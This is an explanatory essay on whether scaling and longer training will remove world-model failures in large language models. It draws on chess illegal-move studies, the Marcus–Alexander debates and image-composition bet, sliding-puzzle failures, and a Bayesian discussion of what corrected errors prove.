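# Whether scaling and longer training will remove world-model failures in large language models

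## What a world-model failure is, and two explanations for it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text and answer by writing more. They sometimes make errors that suggest they do not keep track of the situation they are describing, such as moving a chess piece that is no longer on the board or misstating which year comes next. Developers often correct the examples that become famous, but people disagree about whether larger models and longer training will remove this kind of error. Much of the disagreement is about what causes it.

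In June 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a typical case from chess in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained that the knight is the only piece that jumps. Yet in a game a reader had sent him, ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight.

A world model is a system's internal representation of a situation's objects, their state and the rules by which they change. The system updates this representation and uses it to answer. In chess, it would include where each piece stands, whose turn it is and how each piece moves. A world-model failure, such as the queen's jump, is an error that a system would not make if it kept a correct world model of the situation.

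Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. How much such a model has to do is less settled. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale that the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed, with the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun, then an orrery (a moving mechanical model), which also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and finally a simulator, which can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

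For experiments on neural networks one needs something stricter. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", offer a definition that a laboratory can test. Let $W$ be the world, say all chess positions that games can reach, and let $\alpha$ turn each position into the input that the network receives, say the list of moves so far. The network first computes an internal state from the input (call this step $f_1$) and then an answer from the internal state. The internal state contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

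$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

for every $w$ in $W$, where $\varphi(w)$ is a simple description of the world, such as the piece on each square. In practice the match is only approximate. Put in words, a simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers gives you the board. The formula has to be simple because a complicated enough $g$ could work out the board by itself, and then the credit would belong to $g$. Li and his co-authors add that the same kind of formula must fail on the raw input, since otherwise the network has learned nothing that was not already lying there.

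This definition does not depend on how well the network performs. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table, and few people would say it had a model of the game. So correct answers do not prove that a network has a world model. People more often forget that wrong answers do not prove it lacks one.

### Missing, partial or unused

Three different conditions inside ChatGPT could explain the queen's jump. ChatGPT may have no internal board and only continue the text in a way that resembles other games. It may have a partial board that is right about most pieces but wrong about that knight. Or it may have a complete and correct board but fail to use it when picking the move. Arguments about world models often conflate these possibilities.

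Many researchers support the partial view. Quanta Magazine says today's models learn "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb that work in particular circumstances and may contradict each other. For example, a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan did much worse once researchers closed 1% of the streets.

There is now direct evidence that an LLM can have a world model without using it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, assigned fruit names to the points of small grids, such as four by four. The LLM reads a random walk of 48 to 80 steps over the grid as a plain list of fruits. It then sees a few pairs of fruits that illustrate "two steps to the right" and has to apply the same move to a new fruit. Earlier in 2026, Lepori and colleagues had found that LLMs fail at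 this task, even when the layout of the grid can be read off their internal states.

Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own walk and its own placement of the fruits. Accuracy rose in all three main models and on all five grid shapes, with gains that levelled off as examples were added. A linear probe (a simple read-out, like $g$ in the definition above) recovered which points were neighbours about equally well with and without the examples, so the examples had not given the model a better map. They had shifted the map to a different part of the internal state. Erasing it there harmed predictions more than erasing the map had without examples, with both measured against erasing something random of the same size. In this task, then, the model had the map all along, and the prompt affected how much the model used it. Finding a prompt or setting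 that brings out an ability a model already has is called elicitation.

The grids are tiny, though, and the control rules out only the effect of erasing something arbitrary, as the paper points out. Marcus mentions a similar finding by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, that LLMs can encode simple propositions faithfully and still fail to decode them faithfully. He guesses that the encoding would also become unreliable if the propositions were more numerous and complicated. A chess game is much more complex than a sixteen-point grid, so he could be right about chess even if the grid result holds up.

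### How LLMs learn

An LLM is trained mainly to predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The procedure has no step that deals specifically with boards or pieces.

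A model trained to predict the next token might still form something like a board internally. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that people who rule this out confuse the pressure that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but those brains can still do arithmetic. He cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude counts in an unusual way, representing the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce internal structure, but it gives no reason to expect the right structure for chess in particular.

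Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data and computing power without changing the method. Longer training means more training steps for a model of the same size, and it can have effects of its own. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers at OpenAI accidentally left a network training far beyond the usual stopping point, by which time networks have normally begun to memorise their data and do worse on anything new. This network suddenly became almost perfect on test patterns it had not seen, an effect the researchers called grokking.

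Developers also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are neither scaling nor longer training in this sense. In fine-tuning, they take a model after its main training and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as example answers or a particular kind of task. To make a reasoning model, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over them, without anyone having programmed those strategies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains to such systems, alongside the continued growth of the models.

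A reasoning model can write out the position of the pieces before it moves, so it relies less on an internal representation of the board. A new release usually combines more scale, new data, new fine-tuning and more reasoning, so when an error disappears between two releases, an outsider can't tell from that alone which change removed it.

### Marcus's argument from chess

Marcus defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of entities, which is a stricter standard than a pattern that a probe can find. His examples include databases, physics engines and the running record an ant keeps of its position to find its way home. A world model can be incomplete, but it has to be trustworthy. Programmers build world models into conventional programs. Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s, for example, kept a board and updated it after every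 move. Nobody can point to the data structure that holds the board in an LLM, and Marcus thinks that much of what goes wrong with LLMs comes from designing them without an explicit world model.

Marcus treats chess as an easy case because its rules never change and are surely in the training data, along with (presumably) millions of games. A system that could extract a world model from text alone should be able to extract one of chess. Marcus then uses the stage of the game to distinguish imitating moves from tracking the board. After White's first move, only 20 positions are possible and few of them are common, so a model can produce a sensible reply from statistics alone. By the middle of the game, there are billions of possible positions and memorised games help much less. A model that only imitates should start to play illegal moves at about that point, and Marcus says that LLMs often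 do.

Besides the queen he cites the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who tested the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and got illegal moves out of o3 after four moves in one game and six in another. (That is very early for a failure of the middle game. It fits the account if Acher had left the familiar openings almost at once.)

Marcus extends the argument beyond chess. Most of life has no rulebook, so he expects a system that cannot form a model of chess to do no better elsewhere, and he concludes that LLMs "never induce proper worlds of anything". He explains a wide range of other errors the same way. ChatGPT described the American actor Harry Shearer as British, though Wikipedia gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. In a game of tic-tac-toe with y and z in place of X and O, Grok 3 missed Marcus's three in a row and kept playing.

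Marcus's "never" goes further than his own evidence. He grants one solid result on the other side, a January 2023 report that a network had formed an internal model of the Othello board. He calls that model "alleged" and knows of no equivalent for a more complicated game. But one such case is enough to change the question from whether this kind of training can produce a world model to how often and how reliably it does.

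The other weak step is the one from illegal moves to a missing board. Suppose that a model tracked every piece but lost one now and then. It too would play the opening well and go wrong later, since each move is another chance to slip. What Marcus's examples do support is that the LLMs of mid-2025 had no *reliable* model of the board, and for his practical warnings that is sufficient. (In an earlier round of a long argument with Marcus, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander had answered that human world models are messy approximations as well.)

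### Kreinin's version

Six weeks after Marcus's essay, the programmer Yossi Kreinin, writing as yosefk (2025), made a related argument in *LLMs aren't world models*. When he plays chess against an LLM, he makes weak moves on purpose, because the good ones appear many times in the model's training data. In his latest attempt, the model lost track of the board by move 9. This is one person's game against a model he does not name, so it carries little weight as a measurement, but his explanation is more interesting. He writes that LLMs have not learned that legal moves depend on where the pieces are, because knowing this would hardly help them predict the text of chess games.

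That claim seems too strong for a single game, because the position rules out most of the moves that chess notation can express. It is more plausible for training as a whole, if chess is a small part of the text and tracking the board more accurately would barely improve the average prediction.

Unlike Marcus, Kreinin then concedes that LLMs may fail at chess for silly reasons that developers could easily fix but never bothered to, since nobody uses LLMs as chess engines and whatever they learned about chess they learned "by accident". He therefore turns to subjects nearer to what developers care about. He asked an LLM for the formula that the drawing program Krita uses to blend a partly transparent layer with the one beneath it, and it replied that there is no formula. He admits that a different prompt would get the correct explanation, but he thinks this shows only that the model has learned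 which words follow which question. Someone on the other side would call it successful elicitation, and the example alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

His claim is narrower than his title. He argues that LLMs form world models only by accident, and that neither theory nor evidence justifies relying on them to do so across any broad, well-defined set of circumstances.

### What each explanation predicts

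An opponent could accept Kreinin's account of chess in full and reply that if a model lacks a representation of the board because training hardly rewarded one, developers can reward it. On this explanation, the specification problem, the errors come from how the training objective, the data or the prompt specifies the task, and specifying it better removes them without a new kind of system. For example, according to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a model trained with ICoT (implicit chain of thought) developed an efficient internal structure for multiplying numbers that never appeared under standard training.

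The rival explanation is that the errors come from a general limitation in how LLMs learn, so that correcting one leaves others of the same kind. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts this most clearly. In one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves in a small sliding puzzle and let pieces vanish and reappear. According to the post, LLMs would have no difficulty with such tasks if developers trained them on those tasks, but all their other training did not carry over to problems a schoolchild could solve. Kreinin goes further and says that LLMs will "never" do certain things, in the sense that the equation of a straight line never gives a parabola. Better results after training on a task would be evidence against Kreinin's version but not against the forum post's.

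The sliding puzzle also has an awkward sequel for the general limitation. When the question first described such puzzles in the abstract, Claude named a suitable algorithm, and on then receiving the concrete puzzle it wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution. The model had a method and had not applied it. (The program kept track of the pieces this time, so the episode says little about whether Claude could have done so internally.)

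A patch is a change that corrects a known example or narrow task without improving the wider ability that the example or task was meant to test. An unseen variant is a new question that needs the same ability as a known one, but which nobody can have trained the model on or corrected individually. For the queen's jump, an unseen variant could be a position from a game played tomorrow in which a bishop blocks a rook.

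| | General limitation | Specification problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Fewer errors in familiar situations; errors persist in unfamiliar ones | Little change while training and prompts still ask for something else; large change once they ask for the ability |
| A narrow correction | Works as a patch: the known example goes, others of its kind stay | If it asks for the ability itself, related errors in that domain go too |
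| Unseen variants | Accuracy drops well below that on known examples | Accuracy holds up, given suitable training or a suitable prompt |

Scaling can lower average error rates under both explanations, because more data covers more situations. A falling average is therefore weak evidence for either. Tests on unseen variants distinguish between the two explanations better, provided that they also use more than one way of asking.

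The two explanations can also both be true. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) describes a dinner at which a biologist said she expected AI to struggle to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Dwarkesh does not dispute this, but he argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, that jobs consist of hundreds of such small tasks, and that a human worker doesn't need a separate training program for each. The researcher was describing a specification problem and Dwarkesh a general limitation, both in the same task.

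Developers' behaviour suggests that they face this in practice. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how laboratories find or generate data for one niche after another, and build simulated environments for models to practise narrow sets of tasks, such as using a web browser. Rogers (2026) asked in a talk why developers tune their training data mixtures to benchmarks if more computing power is the solution. This evidence is indirect because, as Dwarkesh acknowledges, building in a common skill once can be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job, even if the model could.

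A lot therefore depends on transfer between domains. If training a model to track a chessboard also made it better at sliding puzzles and at remembering who left which jacket in which closet, developers could improve performance in many domains by specifying only a few. If it improved only chess, they would have to specify every domain separately, which would itself be a general limitation, even though each failure would be easy to fix on its own.

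## What a corrected error proves: the argument since 2020

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, got wrong. GPT-2 could only continue a text, so he wrote the beginnings of sentences for it to finish. It gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that learning from text alone had failed despite every advantage, and that it was time to invest in other approaches.

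Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote new prompts for it and discussed the results in MIT Technology Review in August. In one continuation, a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice killed the drinker. In another, a host who couldn't get a dining table through a doorway sawed the door in half. They published all 157 runs online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), scoring 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

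They rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them out on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without recording how many. So the list is good evidence that GPT-3 made certain kinds of error, but it doesn't show how often GPT-3 made them in ordinary use.

### The re-tests of 2022

In June 2022 Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 a selection of prompts from both lists and published the results as *My Bet* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four and a half. Alexander saw a cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails at some trivial task and says the task needs real intelligence, a bigger model then does it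 easily, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks.

Alexander also tried a similar question alongside each original to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and he reports that it had not. Testing these unseen variants makes his case stronger than rerunning only the originals would. But he didn't publish the variants or the answers to them, so readers can't check the most informative part of his test.

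Alexander thought some of the remaining errors came from the prompts. In one prompt, a speaker says they grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and the model has to fill in the language they speak fluently. The newer model still chose Spanish. But Americans don't tell each other in English that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a reasonable way to complete the sentence. When Alexander asked instead for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. A change in elicitation corrected the answer, which supports treating at least this error as a specification problem.

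Marcus replied the next day with *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw no sign that the models had acquired a cognitive model of the world. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so it may have trained on his examples. New failures were also still easy to find. Researchers had just discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some well-known tests. Davis found a question that this prompt failed on with his first try, when he asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, because a new cow takes that long to be born.

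Davis then ran the full Technology Review list on the newer model and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had. The newer model gave fewer wild answers and corrected some errors, but it also got some items wrong that the old one had got right. Davis pointed out that Alexander couldn't have noticed these new errors because he had re-tested only the failures.

The 2020 list supports that objection. Most prompts on it ran twice, once with the setting that always gives the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. In one run, GPT-3's answer to the table prompt was to saw the door in half. In the other, it was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a success. When the prompt asked what went wrong when someone stirred lemonade with a cigarette, one answer drifted to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The other said the cigarette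 butt got stuck in the glass, which also counted as a success. Alexander listed both the table and the lemonade among the errors that the newer model had corrected, although the old model had already given an acceptable answer to each. Anyone who collects a model's failures and reruns *the same model* under slightly different conditions will see some of them disappear.

The gains on the GPT-3 list may owe more to fine-tuning than to scaling. The full title of Alexander's post is *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, but Marcus identifies the newer model as InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions.

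The old errors did keep disappearing. After GPT-4 came out, the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Marcus had expected something of the kind. In his 2022 reply, he had offered to bet that within a day of unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus to win.

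By this point Alexander and Marcus made nearly the same short-term predictions. Both expected known errors to be fixed and a determined critic to find new ones. They disagreed about where this would lead. Alexander gave a 66% chance that a language model would appear before 2030 that made few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning and could, for instance, outperform a ten-year-old. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. One child is a small sample, but her result is a fair objection to inferring from a score like GPT-3's that a world model must be missing altogether.

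### The bet on images

Alexander did make a bet that month, with a reader called Vitor, about programs that draw pictures from a description. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but combine the parts wrongly, putting the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt had put it on the fox. Vitor thought that getting such relations right required an actual internal world model. Image programs are not strictly LLMs, but he saw the same failure in language models. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means building or understanding a whole from its parts and their relations.

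The terms were specific. On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model available and have it draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
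- a 3D image of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art

Alexander would win $100 if at least one picture in ten was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. The writer Gwern would decide any dispute.

Three months later Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had produced three correct scenes, with robots in place of the humans because it would not draw people. His readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company called Surge, had his staff judge the same pictures, and they accepted only the cat. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

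| Date | Model | Who counted | Correct out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (same pictures) | Chen's team | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

The scores depend a good deal on the judge. For Imagen 3, a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, counted four prompts as correct, using only four pictures per prompt. Forecasters also misjudged the pace. The community prediction on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but the answer was no.

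On July 8, 2025, Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced and retracted victories without consulting him. Alexander apologised. Since the models differed in more than size, the result is better evidence for Alexander's forecast about the date than for any claim about scaling.

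Marcus answered the next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but disputed the announcement's claim that AI would "master image compositionality". The five prompts had been public for three years, and a developer can generate extra training data for any known problem. So he wrote a new prompt asking for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. In one picture the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen such failures in under an hour and predicted that similar ones would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

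In *Open Thread 390* Alexander replied that contamination could not explain the result, since GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus had supplied one such prompt himself, and GPT-4o had correctly drawn a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten changed the details of two prompts that Marcus had used against image models in 2022. ChatGPT correctly drew both new versions, a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. The commenter then tried a prompt from one of Marcus's newer posts, for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that shows 3:20, and got many errors.

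These are informal tests by people who each had a side, but they do form a pattern. GPT-4o mostly managed new prompts of about the same complexity as the bet's, and failed on prompts with more parts or stranger ones. Alexander had found this limit too. When he asked for a single picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper to read and a raven holding a key, GPT-4o couldn't quite do it. If OpenAI had only patched the five known prompts, the frisbee and the blocks should have failed as well. The results look more like a real improvement in the ability, with a ceiling. (Some of the errors may not concern the scene at all. The reader noticed that the image generator likes to set every clock to 10:10, and argued that this is a fault in drawing, since the model had evidently understood which time he wanted.)

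### Sotala's refusal to update

In April 2025, shortly before the bet came due, Kaj Sotala tried to settle in advance what a correction would prove. His LessWrong post with the sliding puzzle, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, lists failures that he considers strong evidence that LLMs will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without some new breakthrough, because a general intelligence has to notice when a problem is new and adapt to it. But he also writes that if a later model solves every item on his list, this will be "zero evidence" that it can reach AGI, because developers might have read the post and trained on the items.

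His puzzle has six named pieces and three empty squares. A move slides one piece into an empty square next to it, but not diagonally. The task is to find the smallest number of moves.

```
Start                      Target
Sun    Leaf    -           Snake  Star   Flower
Bell   Snake   Star        -      Sun    -
-      Flower  -           Leaf   -      Bell
```

The shortest solution takes 15 moves, and one can prove this without a computer. Counting horizontally and vertically, Sun, Snake and Star are each two squares from their targets, and Leaf, Bell and Flower are each three. These distances add up to 15, and a move brings at most one piece one square closer, so no solution can be shorter. A valid solution of that length starts with Bell down, Snake left and Flower right.

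Besides Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers made pieces disappear, Sotala tried DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. All four moved a piece diagonally at some point. GPT-4.5's answer described its 30 moves as minimal "after careful consideration". Claude succeeded only when Sotala asked for a method first, which he says is common with LLMs.

Several readers tried newer or stronger models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved the puzzle by writing a search program, without anyone first asking them for a method. The newly released o4-mini-high gave the right number and, when asked, a valid list of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the correct search but reported 23 moves without running it. One reader solved the puzzle by hand using only typed text, as a model would, and kept losing track of the pieces. His difficulty weakens the argument that losing track of pieces shows a defect specific to LLMs, although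 he noticed his errors and the models in Sotala's tests mostly did not.

Another reader objected that people keep citing failures as proof that LLMs can't reach AGI, and the next models overcome them within months. Sotala answered that even after LLMs were trained on everything on his list, he expected them to keep showing puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks that nobody had trained them on.

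Sotala did change his mind about reasoning models. He originally put the chance that they would make no difference to the overall picture at about 70%. A commenter argued that long training in reasoning might supply the feedback that LLMs lacked. Sotala then considered how this could help, and imagined a model that routinely checks whether anything it has written is strange or contradicts what came before. That check would catch most of his examples, and it isn't specific to any of them. He lowered his estimate to at most 30%.

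Later comments under the post offer evidence for both sides. One of Sotala's examples was o1 repeatedly losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trick. A reader found that GPT-5 still lost to it in its ordinary mode, while the version that reasons first blocked the trick and won. Another comment, apparently Sotala's own, reports that Claude Opus 4 repeatedly judged that a coach's messages broke a ten-sentence maximum because they had *fewer* than ten sentences.

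### How much a correction should count

The failures Sotala reported can be strong evidence against LLMs even if successes two years later are no evidence for them. Passing a test would normally count at least a little in a model's favour, but by then everybody had seen these tests, which nobody had prepared for when the models failed them.

A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a new model is out, and either its developers patched the known errors ($N$, for narrow) or they improved the wider ability ($G$, for general). After an observation $E$, Bayes' rule gives

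$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

With even prior odds, the first fraction on the right is 1. Suppose $E$ is the new model getting a famous public item right, with probability 0.95 under general improvement and 0.90 under a patch. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability of general improvement rises from 50% to 51%. Suppose instead that $E$ is the model solving a set of unseen variants, with probability 0.90 under general improvement and 0.20 under a patch. The ratio is then 4.5, and the probability of general improvement rises from 50% to 82%. If the model fails the variants, that probability falls from 50% to 11%.

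More public items don't help much. Fifteen corrected items, as many as in the GPT-4 re-test, would take the probability to 69% if they were independent, but they aren't, because a developer who trains on one item from a published list will probably train on the rest.

So Sotala is right not to update when models solve the items he listed, or at least the update should be too small to matter. But success on unseen variants, such as fresh sliding puzzles, new tic-tac-toe traps and new stories about jackets in closets, should count as some evidence. Sotala doesn't deny this, and he says he would change his mind if scaling improved generalisation at the rate it used to. But his expectation of deficiencies in "other important tasks" needs a limit. There will always be another task, so the prediction can fail only if he says beforehand which tasks count.

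Being on the list is also not quite the right criterion. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, seven months before Sotala's post appeared, so it can't have trained on his puzzle. For o1 the puzzle was an unseen variant even though it was public by the time the reader tried it, and its success should have counted for something. (As with Claude's program, it counts towards choosing a method, not towards tracking the pieces internally.)

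The 0.20 may also be too low. If a developer fixes an error by generating thousands of similar examples, as Marcus suspects developers do, the fix will also cover variants that differ only in names and colours. With 0.60 instead of 0.20, success on the variants yields 60% rather than 82%. Success with blocks in different colours is therefore weaker evidence than success with a new kind of scene.

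The same arithmetic applies to Marcus's counterexamples. He can try as many prompts as he likes and publish the ones that fail. Suppose he would find half a dozen failures within an hour with probability 0.99 if GPT-4o were merely patched, and 0.90 if it had really improved but was still far from perfect. Finding them would then lower the probability of general improvement only from 50% to 48%, so his counterexamples are about as uninformative as the corrections he objects to. He could learn much more in the same hour by writing fifty prompts before looking at any picture and reporting how many failed.

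## Chess and training data: GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct

Chess avoids much of the trouble with hand-picked prompts. A program can play hundreds of games against a model and check whether each move is legal. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, so testers don't have to write unseen variants themselves. They mostly report a legal-move rate and an Elo rating. The legal-move rate is the share of a model's moves that are legal on the first attempt. An Elo rating estimates playing strength from results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. Ratings from different pools of opponents are not directly comparable.

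On September 18, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It was a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, whereas OpenAI had fine-tuned the models behind ChatGPT to hold conversations. That day Grant Slatton (2023) posted that the new model could play chess at about 1800 Elo, roughly the strength of a good club player. He had earlier tried and failed to build a chess bot on the larger GPT-4, which lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when his prompts described the board. Another tester, whose post appears in Slatton's thread, had the new model play 150 games against the chess engine Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Of its 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves.

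These results are now out of date, as are all the pre-2025 results below. But they raise a question directly relevant to scaling: how could an older kind of model keep track of a chess game so much better than GPT-4?

### A game as text

Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format that lists the moves after a few lines of names, ratings and results. A game might begin `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5`, where each number introduces a move by White and a reply by Black. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) explains how to use this format to play against an LLM. A small program sends the model the moves so far, and the model continues the text. The program reads the next move from that continuation, adds the opponent's reply and sends the whole list again.

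The list records only the moves, not the position after each one. In the example, `3. Bb5` is legal only because White's first move took a pawn out of the bishop's way, and `Nf3` leaves out which of the two knights moved. To predict the next move well, a model has to work out the current position from the moves, which researchers call state tracking. Training a model to predict the text of chess games could therefore reward it for forming an internal representation of the board.

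GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was trained to predict text, not to win at chess. Carlini started a game against it with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model responded by bringing out its own king. This is a terrible move but a good prediction, because people who play the Bongcloud usually aren't playing seriously.

Carlini then tested whether the moves leading to a position affect how well the model plays from it, which they would not for an ordinary chess engine. He gave the model puzzles from real games, each with the moves that had been played. When he replaced those moves with legal but absurd ones that led to the same positions, the model solved only about half as many puzzles. Carlini suggests that the strange moves may have made the text look like a game between weak players, so that the model predicted weak moves, or that they may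 have made the model's internal representation of the board less accurate. Only the second would be a world-model failure, and the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Acher's count of illegal moves

Some people presented the new model to Marcus as proof that LLMs create world models. Mathieu Acher, whose later tests of o3 Marcus cites, disagreed with them and set out to reproduce the results Slatton had reported. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) covers 878 games with four OpenAI models, which cost up to $100 to run. The table counts a game as lost if the model produced anything other than a legal move.

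| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal output | Elo estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | none |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 73 | 99% | none |

(The opponent was Stockfish at reduced strength, except in 21 of the text-davinci-003 games, where it was a program that moved at random. Acher's own summary puts GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct at about 1750, because some of its games used a setting that added randomness and weakened its play.)

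A legal-move rate of 99.7% is consistent with illegal moves in 16% of games, because small error rates add up over a long game. If each move has a 99.7% chance of being legal, the chance of playing 50 moves without an error is $0.997^{50}$, or about 86%, so about 14% of games would contain at least one. Acher also measured a rate of 0.3% illegal outputs per move for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

Most of these outputs were not really chess errors. In 53 of the 70 games, the model wrote all or the start of "1-0", the notation for a win by White. It was nearly always playing Black, and Black was clearly lost in most of these games, so one could call this a resignation. Acher's prompt may have encouraged it, since the header already gave the result as 1-0. In other games, the model left a pawn promotion unfinished or began a written comment. Excluding all these cases, Acher found impossible moves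 in six games, or 1.4% of the total, over some 23,000 moves.

Acher examined eight of the remaining impossible moves by hand, including two from a separate set of games. In three, the model moved a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king. In another three, a piece jumped over one in its way, like the queen in Marcus's example. If GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had an internal representation of the board, it was sometimes wrong or the model sometimes didn't use it.

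Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, which produces positions that hardly ever occur in real play. Only two of the games contained an illegal move, so the model was not just recalling common openings. If it were imitating play without representing the board, as Marcus argues, illegal moves should have been common in these games.

GPT-4 made a worse kind of error. Only 0.66% of its moves were illegal, but the position ruled out nearly all of these, and they had no simple correction. Acher concluded that training a model for chat had made it worse at chess, and called his results the first solid evidence of this. The results suggest as much, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct differed in more than chat training. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data for either, and Acher had to prompt them differently, as he acknowledges.

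His table also counts against any explanation based on chat alone. The older text-davinci-003 was a completion model too and received the same kind of prompt, yet it produced illegal moves in 72 of its 73 games, none of which lasted more than 20 moves. Being a completion model was not enough, so an explanation has to account for the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and other completion models as well as the gap between it and GPT-4.

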